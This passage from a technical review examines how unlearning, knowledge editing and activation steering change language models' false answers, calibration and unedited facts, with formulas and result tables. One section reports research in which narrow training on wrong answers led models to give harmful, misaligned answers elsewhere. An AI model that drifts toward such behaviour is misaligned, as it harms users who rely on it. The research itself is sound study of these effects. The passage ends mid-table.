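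If this was the task, the low scores are an odd sign that a model tends to invent answers. A model that had become more tolerant of falsehoods should say "no" more often, which would bring its score closer to 80%. To score 0.382, a model that answered every question "yes" or "no" would have to call more than half of the accurate responses hallucinated.

However, the refusal methods' high scores are hard to explain if the task was yes/no. Llama scored 0.918 after DPO with refusals, well above the 80.5% for always saying "no" and the 79.4% ChatGPT scored in the original tests. Learning to refuse questions about a public figure is unlikely to make a model that much better at spotting errors. The score would be easier to explain if the models wrote their own answers and every refusal counted as free of hallucination. Ye and colleagues suspect that the scoring favored refusals.

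Refusals can spread far enough to have this effect. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to make a version of Llama-2-7B refuse questions about ten fictitious authors. When they asked it about real authors, its replies contained only about 0.5% of the words in the right answers.

This reading also has a gap, because HaluEval's human labels apply to ChatGPT's responses. Scoring new answers would require another judge, and Ye and colleagues do not describe one. Refusals could also raise a yes/no score if the scoring program counted only wrong verdicts as errors. Publishing the models' replies would resolve the question. If the task was yes/no, the overall share of "yes" replies alone would show how much of the fall came from a change in the models' preference for "yes" or "no". EvalScope reports that share by default.

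### Lost knowledge also raises the error rate

The formal definition of spillover does not separate invention from forgetting. Write *f*_θ₀ for the original model, *f*_θ for the unlearned one and *a*\* for the right answer to a question *q* outside the target. Ye and colleagues say that spillover has occurred when there is a significant increase in the probability of a wrong answer:

$$\Pr[f_\theta(q) \neq a^*] > \Pr[f_{\theta_0}(q) \neq a^*]$$

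They distinguish this from ordinary forgetting because it involves a greater tendency to fabricate. But their formula measures only difference from the right answer, so a refusal or gibberish can count as well as a made-up date.

Methods that never train on false answers can also meet this definition. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, combined gradient ascent on some fictitious authors with ordinary training on others. Accuracy fell by 2 points on neighbouring authors and by 18 points on general knowledge. They analysed hallucinations only for the forgotten authors, so these extra errors could be inventions, refusals or gibberish.

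Lost knowledge could also explain part of the fall in Ye and colleagues' scores. On Llama, the counterfactual methods lowered retained accuracy by 39 to 51 points and the others by 13 to 26. One way to rule this out is a damage-matched control, in which random changes reduce a model's general ability by about the same amount. The experiment has no such control, but three of the Mistral models offer a rough substitute, because they kept almost the same amount of knowledge:

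| Mistral-7B | Retained accuracy | HaluEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.584 | 0.772 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.574 | 0.764 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.590 | 0.706 |

Counterfactual tuning still has the worst score, by 6 to 7 points. This is evidence that training on falsehoods has an effect of its own, but a much smaller one than Llama's 33-point fall suggests. The evidence comes from one model, and Ye and colleagues used a single random seed and do not report how much scores vary between runs. A similar comparison isn't possible for Llama, because even its least damaged counterfactual model kept much less knowledge than the most damaged of the other models.

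One result suggests that general forgetting does not explain everything. In a separate set of training runs, Llama scored 63.4% on MMLU after plain counterfactual tuning. Zare Zade and colleagues measured 63.8% for the unmodified model, so the tuned model probably kept almost all its knowledge of school and university subjects. The two scores come from different papers, and neither paper gives a HaluEval score for those runs.

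### Contradictory false facts

Ye and colleagues blame some of the collateral damage on inconsistent training data. Developers often generate false passages one at a time, so one may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Less obvious conflicts arise when separate changes to a father and a grandfather produce an impossible family. The researchers call both problems knowledge conflict.

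Contradictions can make training less stable. Write *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the gradients of the loss on two passages, the directions in which a change to the weights would raise each loss fastest. A small training step of size *η* on the first passage changes the loss on the second by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal L_2 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

If the gradients from two passages point the same way, learning one passage helps the model learn the other. If they point in opposite directions, learning about Beijing partly undoes what the model learned about Tokyo. Training then keeps changing the weights without converging on either answer, and the extra changes may damage unrelated knowledge.

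Ye and colleagues found that the gradients opposed each other in fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, but in nearly half of the pairs of false ones. They then made a set of false passages that were consistent with each other. They extracted a person's facts from a biography and had a language model change them together, so that if the birthplace became Beijing, the country became China. A language model wrote 500 passages from the altered profile, and a program rejected any that departed from it. Almost no pairs of these passages had opposing gradients, and the average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.694. Repetition may account for some of this agreement, since all 500 passages draw on the same short list of facts.

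Llama was then trained on different mixtures of consistent and ordinary false passages. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies, assuming the original model scored the same as in the main experiment.

| Consistent passages | Target accuracy | Retained accuracy | Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
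| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

Consistent passages improved forgetting, lowering target accuracy from 0.488 to 0.376, but retained accuracy stayed almost the same. So conflict explains some of the high Retain Cost, but not why Llama loses so much other knowledge. Even with fully consistent passages, Llama's Retain Cost was higher than with any of the suppression or refusal methods.

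Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result. The target accuracies support this conclusion, since they improve only at 100%, but the Retain Cost was already falling at 75% and 90%. AltPO also counts against their explanation, because it deliberately trains several alternative answers to each question yet has the lowest Retain Cost of the counterfactual methods. AltPO differs from the other methods in other ways too, so this doesn't refute the explanation.

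Contradictory data could also encourage invention more directly. A model trained on both Beijing and Tokyo for the same person may learn to answer with any plausible city, which is close to learning to make up answers in general. A model trained on a consistent biography has one set of false facts to memorise. If this explanation is right, consistent passages should reduce spillover, but Ye and colleagues give no HaluEval scores for models trained on them.

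### False details added to correct answers

A model can also give the right answer and then add invented details. Zare Zade and colleagues trained models to forget 20 of 200 fictitious authors, then asked for the birth date of one they should have remembered, Chukwu Akabueze. Two NPO models gave the correct date but added a biography that the researchers describe as hallucinated. One biography included a doctor father, a nurse mother and a Nigerian Writers Award. The other described him as an actor and film director. The gradient-ascent models repeated meaningless fragments, and most of the refusal-trained models replied "I'm not sure."

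ROUGE-L recall misses these additions because it measures only how much of the right answer's wording appears in the reply. Zare Zade and colleagues also used an entailment score, in which a separate model checks whether the reply agrees in substance with the right answer. The table compares NPO with refusal tuning that also protects the model's answers to retained questions. Each method was used to make a model forget the same 20 authors.

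| | NPO: wording | NPO: entailment | Protected refusal tuning: wording | Protected refusal tuning: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 91.9% | 72.0% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| General facts | 88.0% | 50.4% | 88.6% | 82.1% |

Both models reproduced nearly all the right words, but NPO's replies were judged to agree with the truth much less often. The gap on general facts is striking because those facts have little to do with the fictitious authors. False additions would explain it well, but so would repetition or garbled text after a correct answer, and NPO's replies to these questions were more repetitive on average. The entailment score doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from invention.

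One possible cause is that NPO lowers the probability of the whole target answer. If that includes the token that marks the answer's end, the model may become less likely to stop in general. It would then continue with whatever usually follows a birth date, such as parents, schools and prizes, and produce false details without having been trained on falsehoods. Limiting the length of replies would help test this. If this explanation is right, the invented details should mostly disappear and the correct dates should remain.

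### Does training on false answers spread?

Studies outside unlearning offer more evidence that narrow training on falsehoods can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. On new questions about the same subject, the models gave answers about as wrong as those they had learned. On unrelated open-ended questions, the share of misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong mathematics to over 60% after training on the most absurd. MMLU scores barely changed.

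The experiment counted misaligned answers, not factual errors, so it does not show that a model trained on false mathematics also invents historical dates. The researchers also measured how far the models' activations moved along eight directions associated with traits such as dishonesty and hallucination. The activations moved most along the directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Hallucination was not in the top three, which is weak evidence against a general tendency to make up facts.

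A second experiment comes closer to counterfactual unlearning, because each model learned one false version of a recent event. Some training sets came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and others described a coherent world in which it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment arises when a model asserts something that it still represents internally as false. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, misalignment on one set of questions correlated strongly with how strongly the model still represented the true fact (*r* = 0.96).

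If the same holds for unlearning, famous targets are the riskiest, because the model has learned the true facts from many sources and a few false passages may not displace them. All of RWKU's targets are famous. The result also somewhat supports the idea that one consistent biography would cause less spillover than contradictory ones, although the experiment measured a different kind of harm.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning (2025)* reports that training Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to be more factual in one domain also made them more factual in others, though less than training on those domains directly. The method removed incorrect claims from the training text. Removing claims at random also helped, but less, so the gain did not come only from shorter answers. This makes it plausible that training can spread inaccuracy across domains too.

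Measurements of models' activations are less convincing. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained matched pairs of models, one on true answers and one on false, then trained a probe to tell their activations apart. For four of the five model types, a probe trained on TruthfulQA questions worked almost perfectly on MMLU. But rewording the TruthfulQA questions reduced the probe to little better than guessing, and probes could also distinguish models whose training sets did not differ in honesty, so the probe may not have detected a general trace of dishonesty. The study did not test whether models trained on false answers also gave false answers on other subjects.

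Larger models may be more vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* compares 12 models after narrow fine-tuning on code and on medical data. Six became less truthful on TruthfulQA after both kinds of training, four after neither, and two after only one. This suggests that some models are more susceptible than others regardless of the subject, but the pattern was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). After medical training, larger models lost more truthfulness (*r* = 0.72). TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, not whether they invent answers. But if spillover also increases with model size, Ye and colleagues' results on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models would understate the risk for larger ones.

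## What does knowledge editing do to confidence and judgement on unedited facts?

Like counterfactual tuning, knowledge editing replaces a model's old answer with a new one. The developer usually calculates a small change to a few weight matrices instead of training on many passages. If the new answer is false or empty, the edit removes the old fact. Standard tests of editing check whether the model still answers other questions correctly, but they can miss damage to its judgement, meaning how well its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

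### How an edit rewrites a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats a weight matrix *W* in one of the model's middle layers as a table of keys and values. When the model reads the end of a subject's name, the matrix receives a vector that identifies the subject (the key) and outputs a vector that carries information about it (the value). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps. To move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the method records the key *k*⁎ for the Louvre and searches for a value *v*⁎ that would make the model answer "Rome". It then adds a change to *W* that links the two:

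$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* records how keys vary across a large sample of text. For another subject with key *k*, the output moves by

$$\Delta W\,k = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

This is the earlier single-layer formula with *C*⁻¹ added. Adding *C*⁻¹ reduces the shift for subjects that resemble the Louvre only in ways common to most subjects.

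MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a stricter safeguard. It collects the keys of knowledge to preserve in a matrix *K*₀ and allows only changes that have no effect on them, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, write as

$$\Delta W K_0 = 0$$

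Facts outside *K*₀ have no such guarantee unless their keys are combinations of the protected ones.

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tried to remove knowledge by using the editing method ROME to make Llama-2-7B answer "dummy" to every question about 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. On those questions, the edited model became statistically similar to one never trained on those authors. But its overall score on knowledge it should have kept was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the model never trained on them. When the new answers were plausible falsehoods instead of "dummy", the edited model produced no output for many questions. ROME was built to change single facts, so hundreds of edits to one model are a severe test.

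### Edit success, generalisation and locality

Researchers usually score an edit on three separate measures. Edit success is whether the model prefers the new answer, generalisation is whether it still does when the question is reworded, and locality is whether answers about other subjects stay the same. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, shows why the locality test is necessary. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had an edit success of 100% but got nearly 90% of the questions about neighbouring subjects wrong.

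Xie, Cao and colleagues report in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that models with near-perfect scores are still prone to producing the original answer, so a good score doesn't prove that the old fact is gone. The locality test uses only questions about other subjects, so it can't detect damage to the model's other knowledge about the edited subject.

### Other facts about the same subject

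Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, directly tested what models know about unedited facts after an edit. They used "ripple effect" mainly for changes that should follow from an edit. For example, if an edit moves Lionel Messi to a team in another country, his country of residence should probably change too. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, also includes facts that should stay the same, such as who the musician Prince's mother was after an edit gives him a new sibling.

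The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. After ROME edits to facts about popular subjects, LLaMA-7B correctly answered only 20.6% of the questions about unrelated attributes of the same subject. When they put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, it answered 78.0% correctly. Huang and colleagues found similar damage on GPT-J in 2026. Averaged over five editing methods, the model's answers went from right to wrong for 64.7% of the facts meant to be preserved. AlphaEdit, which includes a constraint meant to protect other knowledge, had the highest rate of the five, at 71.2%.

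The position of the edit probably explains much of this damage. These models process text from left to right, so when a sentence begins with a name, the key at the end of the name is the same whatever follows. An edit to that key changes the value used for every sentence that begins with the name. AlphaEdit can't protect facts that share the edited key, because doing so would block the edit. RippleEdits often puts the attribute first, as in "The mother of Prince is", so its keys can differ, but they probably remain similar.

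Edits may cause more side effects when the subject is famous. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, by Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, suggests that side effects increase when the subject is firmly embedded in the model or has many relations to other things. The LLaMA results fit this, since the model kept 38.9% of unrelated attributes for randomly chosen subjects and 20.6% for popular ones. But GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, kept about 51% for both groups.

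Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures from each edited model by type. After editing with ROME, LLaMA abstained in 45% of its failures, with replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and gave the original answer in 20.5%. The other 34.5% were wrong answers or unrelated text, so at most about a third of the failures were new inventions. In Maccoby and Wang's experiment, gradient ascent produced a much higher proportion, but the models and questions were too different for a close comparison.

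### Predicting which facts will move

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict ripple effects from gradients. If two facts have similar gradients, they depend on the same weights in the same way, so an edit to one should also move the other. For an edited fact *x* and another fact *y*, with questions *q* and answers *a*, they computed

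$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\bigr)$$

The correlation between this similarity and how well an edit carried over to facts that should change was as high as 0.85.

Facts can have similar gradients without following logically from each other. When the researchers changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the edit also created confident falsehoods on neighbouring questions. The edited models answered "Syria" when asked which country he was not a citizen of, and they tended to give the same answer when asked which language he spoke. An intact model would have answered the language question with "English", and a consistent edit would have produced "Arabic".

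In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) looked for effects across unrelated subjects. They compared 11,427 facts by the cosine similarity of the model's activations at one middle layer. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects.

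The researchers then made edits with five methods in three models and measured how much the edits affected 1,000 unedited facts. Activation similarity had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the effect, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. The correlations would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of effect sizes. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama 3. One table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the shift in the model's output scores, and another gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what the text describes as the same comparison.

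An edit can change the probability a model gives to an unedited fact without making the model get that fact wrong. Baser and colleagues measured the size of this change but not its direction, so a correct answer that became more probable counted the same as one that became less probable. Qin and colleagues took direction into account and found no significant correlation with similarity for facts that should have stayed the same. Similarity may therefore predict how much an edit changes the probability of a correct answer without predicting whether that probability falls.

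### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the damage in a model small enough to inspect. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged all of them in three rings, each in a random order. Each fact gave the entity up to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another, such as the entity two places clockwise from number 7 in the first ring. A two-layer model trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them. Its activations also formed rings, so it had learned the overall arrangement as well as the separate facts.

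The researchers used ROME to replace one correct answer with a false one. Accuracy on relations that the edit was meant to preserve fell more when the false answer was further from the true one on the ring. The average drop was about 2 percentage points when the two answers were one place apart, 67 when they were two apart, and 75 when they were three or four apart. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average.

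To measure the distortion, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities in the model's activations. With *D*₀ for the table of distances before the edit and *D* for the table after it,

$$R = \frac{\lVert D - D_0\rVert_F}{\lVert D_0\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Models with a larger *R* lost more accuracy after corrective edits (*r*² = 0.905). In a plot of the most damaged models, the ring was no longer visible. Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering". To put a false neighbour in place, the edit has to move one entity, and the shared weights drag the others out of position.

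One edit to a large language model rarely does this much harm. The researchers also made 36 false edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, in batches of four. The ring of months became more distorted, and scores on a revised version of MMLU fell gradually, as the false answers moved further from the true ones. The same mechanism may therefore operate in real models, but the toy model exaggerates its effect. These experiments measured accuracy rather than confidence. A milder distortion might leave most answers correct while changing how much probability the model gives them.

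### Choosing between memory and a document

Many deployed models look up documents before they answer, and sometimes a document contradicts what the model learned in training. The model's answer can then follow either the document or the training. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether 1,000 edits to other facts change which one the model follows.

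Take a question *q* about a fact that nobody edited. Let *y*_mem be the answer that the original model gives from memory and *y*_alt a different answer. With a passage *c* in the prompt, Anand computed the margin

$$M(q,c) = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c)}{P_\theta(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)}$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the passage gives the answer as Sydney. If the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 2%, the margin is about −3.8, so the model strongly favours the answer from its memory. A margin near zero would mean that the two answers were about equally likely.

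Each question came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, and the others gave the alternative answer as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim backed by unsupported authority. A model with good judgement should accept the update and reject the false claims, and its margin should be larger when it decides correctly. Anand ranked the decisions by margin and computed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is higher when confidence is a worse guide to correctness.

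The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two editing methods. MEMIT made edits in batches of 100. LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of added weights, made edits one fact at a time with cautious settings. As a control, Anand added random noise of the same size as the edits to the same layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

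| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins relative to original | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

The spread column, which covers false claims, shows that the margins for different facts became more alike. The larger AURC shows that the margins also became worse at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be correct. Error among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 0.217 to 0.342, about three times the rise in overall error. A system that acted only on those decisions would therefore have been wrong about one time in three after the edits, up from about one in five.

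LoRA made the model rely more on its memory and MEMIT made it slightly more likely to accept claims in documents, yet the AURC rose by about the same amount, so the edits did more than change how much the model relied on documents. MEMIT's effect also depended on all five of the layers it changed. Changing any one layer alone had almost no effect on the spread, and undoing the change to any one layer restored only about half of it.

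### Is this more than general damage?

The LoRA model's unchanged MMLU score is only limited evidence against general damage. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The LoRA edits also nearly tripled perplexity. When Anand added enough noise to raise perplexity to 25.97, the AURC rose by 0.088, or about 80% of the rise after LoRA. The noise also cut MMLU to 0.3725, so it did not closely match the LoRA edits. Judged by perplexity, however, general damage could account for most of the rise in AURC after LoRA.

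The results for MEMIT are more convincing because it barely changed MMLU or perplexity. Anand compared it with a control model damaged to a similar degree by random noise, which had an MMLU of 0.565 and a perplexity of 12.44, both slightly worse than after MEMIT. On false claims, the relative spread of margins was 0.366 lower after MEMIT than in the control (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452). When the passage agreed with the model's memory, the two did not clearly differ. MEMIT therefore seems to damage the model's handling of conflicting evidence in a way that equally harmful random noise does not.

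It is less clear whether the new facts or the process of writing them causes the effect. For a more aggressive version of LoRA, Anand repeated 100 edits with the new answers shuffled among the questions. The spread shrank by almost the same amount, so Anand treated the effect in that version as an artefact of fine-tuning. The paper gives no shuffled result for the cautious version, which might have the same problem. The cause matters for explaining the effect, but users get worse decisions in either case.

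The effect appeared in every variation Anand tried. For the cautious LoRA, the AURC rose by 0.118 when the test questions also shared no relation with the edited facts, and by 0.135 when they were reworded. On a second dataset with only 66 usable questions, it rose by 0.074. On Mistral-7B, it rose by 0.090, 0.149 or 0.047, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. All three rises were more than ten times the largest in the controls, so the effect is probably real in Mistral too, but its size is uncertain.

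The main comparison used 174 facts that the original model knew confidently under three prompts, so it gives little evidence about facts that the model only half knew. The three conflicting passages gave the same alternative answer and differed only in how they presented it, so the model had to judge them by their wording. Because the model had to choose between two answers and could not abstain or make up a third, the experiment measures how it judges competing claims, not how often it confabulates.

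### Answers with retrieved documents

Anand also let the models answer in their own words. Each question had one correct document, one outdated document and one written to mislead, mixed with 600 irrelevant documents. A search system retrieved three documents for each question, and every model received the same three.

The original model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 47.1% after the cautious LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT, and the edited models followed a misleading document on most questions. The answers they copied from it were false and may have sounded confident, but the models did not invent them.

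The test was deliberately difficult, with all three competing documents appearing for every question. Ordinary searches would produce fewer conflicts and probably a smaller loss. Anand gives no retrieval result for models damaged by noise, so general damage could explain some of the loss.

A fact's margin after editing did not reliably predict whether the answer would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the margin scored 0.701 for LoRA and 0.513 for MEMIT. For MEMIT, the original model's confidence was a better predictor, at 0.603. A developer could use the AURC to compare edited models, but not to decide which individual answers to check.

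### Perfect edit scores in broken models

After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and method had lost nearly all general ability, scoring about the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Qwen edited with AlphaEdit scored 27.5%, Mistral with MEMIT 24.25%, and Mistral with the aggressive LoRA 21.25%. Edit success stayed at 100% in all three, and locality looked normal.

A broken model can pass the edit-success test because the test usually compares only the probabilities of the new and old answers. If the model gives the new answer, "Rome", a probability of one in a million and the old answer, "Paris", one in ten million, the edit counts as a success even though the model would write neither. Asking the model for free-form answers would expose the problem.

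AlphaEdit's collapse depended on the order of the edits and the batch size, which a developer might not think to vary. With the same edits in two other orders, the MMLU score was 0.245 and 0.5175. Batches of 50 edits gave 0.2275, and batches of 200 gave 0.575. Anand estimated how keys vary using 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, but otherwise used the published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The smaller sample might have made the collapses more likely, so they don't show that the published methods always fail at this scale. But measuring only edit success and locality would not have revealed the failure.

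### Too little confidence in the edited facts

Confidence in the edited facts changes differently. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each original model for the true answer and each edited model for the new, false one, then compared the probability of the answer with how often it was right. The table shows results for their five chat models on reworded questions. The confidence figures are calculated from the published accuracy and average gap.

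| Chat model | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after ROME | Confidence after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.6% | 32.0% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.5% | 24.3% | 64.2% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.4% | 14.8% | 65.2% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 25.9% | 43.9% | 43.4% |

In every model, accuracy rose more than confidence. Three models ended up clearly underconfident, Mistral was close to calibrated, and Llama 2 was still slightly overconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods only have to make the new answer more likely than other answers, not raise its probability to match the accuracy.

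Part of the shift comes from low starting accuracy. A model that gets nothing right, as Qwen did before editing, can only be overconfident, so almost any successful edit would move it toward underconfidence. The low starting point doesn't explain why confidence ended up 8 to 13 points below accuracy in three of the models.

Editing may have the opposite effect on questions with more than one reasonable answer. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) argue in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* that an edit toward one answer suppresses the other plausible ones, and that this error spreads if the edit generalises to similar questions. A model edited to give one diagnosis could then become overconfident in it in cases where doctors would consider several.

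Hasegawa and colleagues' finding of underconfidence is compatible with Anand's results, because the two studies measured different properties on different facts. A developer can correct underconfidence by raising every confidence value a little, but AURC also depends on how confidence ranks the answers, which no uniform correction can fix. In Anand's general tests, the expected calibration error was 0.2962 before the LoRA edits and 0.2987 after them, so a developer who checked only that number would have seen almost no change.

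The same model could have both problems. Suppose a developer lets a system answer without human review when its confidence is above a set threshold. After editing, the system could send many correct answers about edited facts for review, while giving more wrong answers about unedited facts without review. Lowering the threshold to accept the answers about edited facts would let through even more of those errors.

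## What does activation steering do to factual answers nearby?

Activation steering removes no knowledge from a model, so the facts return as soon as the developer turns steering off. While steering is on, the model may still give fluent false answers, as it may after unlearning or editing. Published examples show this clearly for the target itself, but there is little evidence on neighbouring facts, and none of the steering studies discussed here measured calibration on them.

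### Adding, removing and clamping

Steering can add a direction to a model's activations or remove the part that lies along it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found each direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, one bringing out a behaviour and the other suppressing it. With *v* for a direction of length one and *n̄* for the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer, they steered by adding

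$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

so *α* = 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

Clamping uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary that Ferrando and colleagues used to find known-entity features. The developer sets a feature to a fixed value −*c*, whatever its current strength *f*ⱼ. With *v*ⱼ for the feature's direction, the activation becomes

$$h' = h - (c + f_j)\,v_j$$

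If a feature has a strength of 20 and the developer clamps it to −500, the activation moves 520 units against that feature's direction.

Stronger steering changes the behaviour more but eventually degrades the text. Ong and colleagues capped the steering strength, *α*, where the output became repetitive or its perplexity rose by more than 20%. Depending on the behaviour, the cap ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.3 to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a strength that suits one model could make another's output unusable. The cap excludes gibberish but doesn't prevent confabulation, because confabulated text is fluent by definition.

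### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour changes others, using 67 behaviours such as thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 96 prompts at five steering strengths. A larger language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. In each model, 47 to 52 behaviours responded reliably to their own steering direction.

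Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, and the median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In a small control, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity between two steering directions, which developers sometimes use to predict side effects, is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair. Plain cosine similarity explained 1% to 19% of the variation in side effects, depending on the model. The best adjusted version, chosen after the results were in, explained 23%.

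Estimating how a steering vector changes as it passes through the later layers gave better predictions. Among the effects this method predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time. Plain cosine similarity gave the correct sign for 66% to 75% of its own largest predictions, so the improvement in predicting the sign was small.

The 67 behaviours do not include factual accuracy, hallucination or calibration. The three closest behaviours, which are disclosing uncertainty, keeping claims within the evidence and being cautious with numbers, describe how a reply is written. A model that added "I'm not certain" to every answer would score higher on disclosing uncertainty even if its warnings were unrelated to its errors. The scoring model also had no reference answers. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours by hand, the ratings agreed well enough with the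 scoring model's for only four, none of which concerns uncertainty.

A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering toward an apparently unrelated behaviour can therefore make a model write more. This may still matter for false answers, because a longer reply has more room for invented details. Ong and colleagues did not check for such details, which Zare Zade and colleagues saw after NPO.

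### The florist and the game developer

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of invention in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. They used steering to make models forget some of TOFU's fictitious authors. One of these fictitious authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has a florist father and a game developer mother, like the author in the earlier example of collapse under RMU.

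Before deployment, the method sorts the forget-set texts into clusters by topic. It records the model's average activation for each cluster, and an average *r* for the retain set. When a question arrives, a small separate text encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. If the cosine similarity to at least one cluster reaches 0.55, the gate opens and steering begins. The method averages the stored activations of the matching clusters into a vector *p*, then removes the part that points along *r*:

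$$v = p - \frac{p\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

It scales *v* to the length of a typical activation, giving *v̂*, subtracts a fraction *α* of it, and restores the activation's original length:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha\hat v}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

The activation therefore turns without growing or shrinking. At *α* = 0.2, an activation of typical length turns by at most about 12 degrees.

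Turani and colleagues asked three steered Llama models how Al-Kuwaiti's parents' jobs had influenced him. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote that his father was a chef, which gave him a love of fine detail, and that his mother was a florist, which gave him a respect for nature. The reply still describes how his parents' jobs influenced Al-Kuwaiti, but it gets the jobs wrong. It also leaks part of the truth, because one parent was a florist.

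The paper gives replies to two more questions:

| Question | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does he write? | Says he is private about it | Describes research and visits to places | Describes contemplation and introspection |
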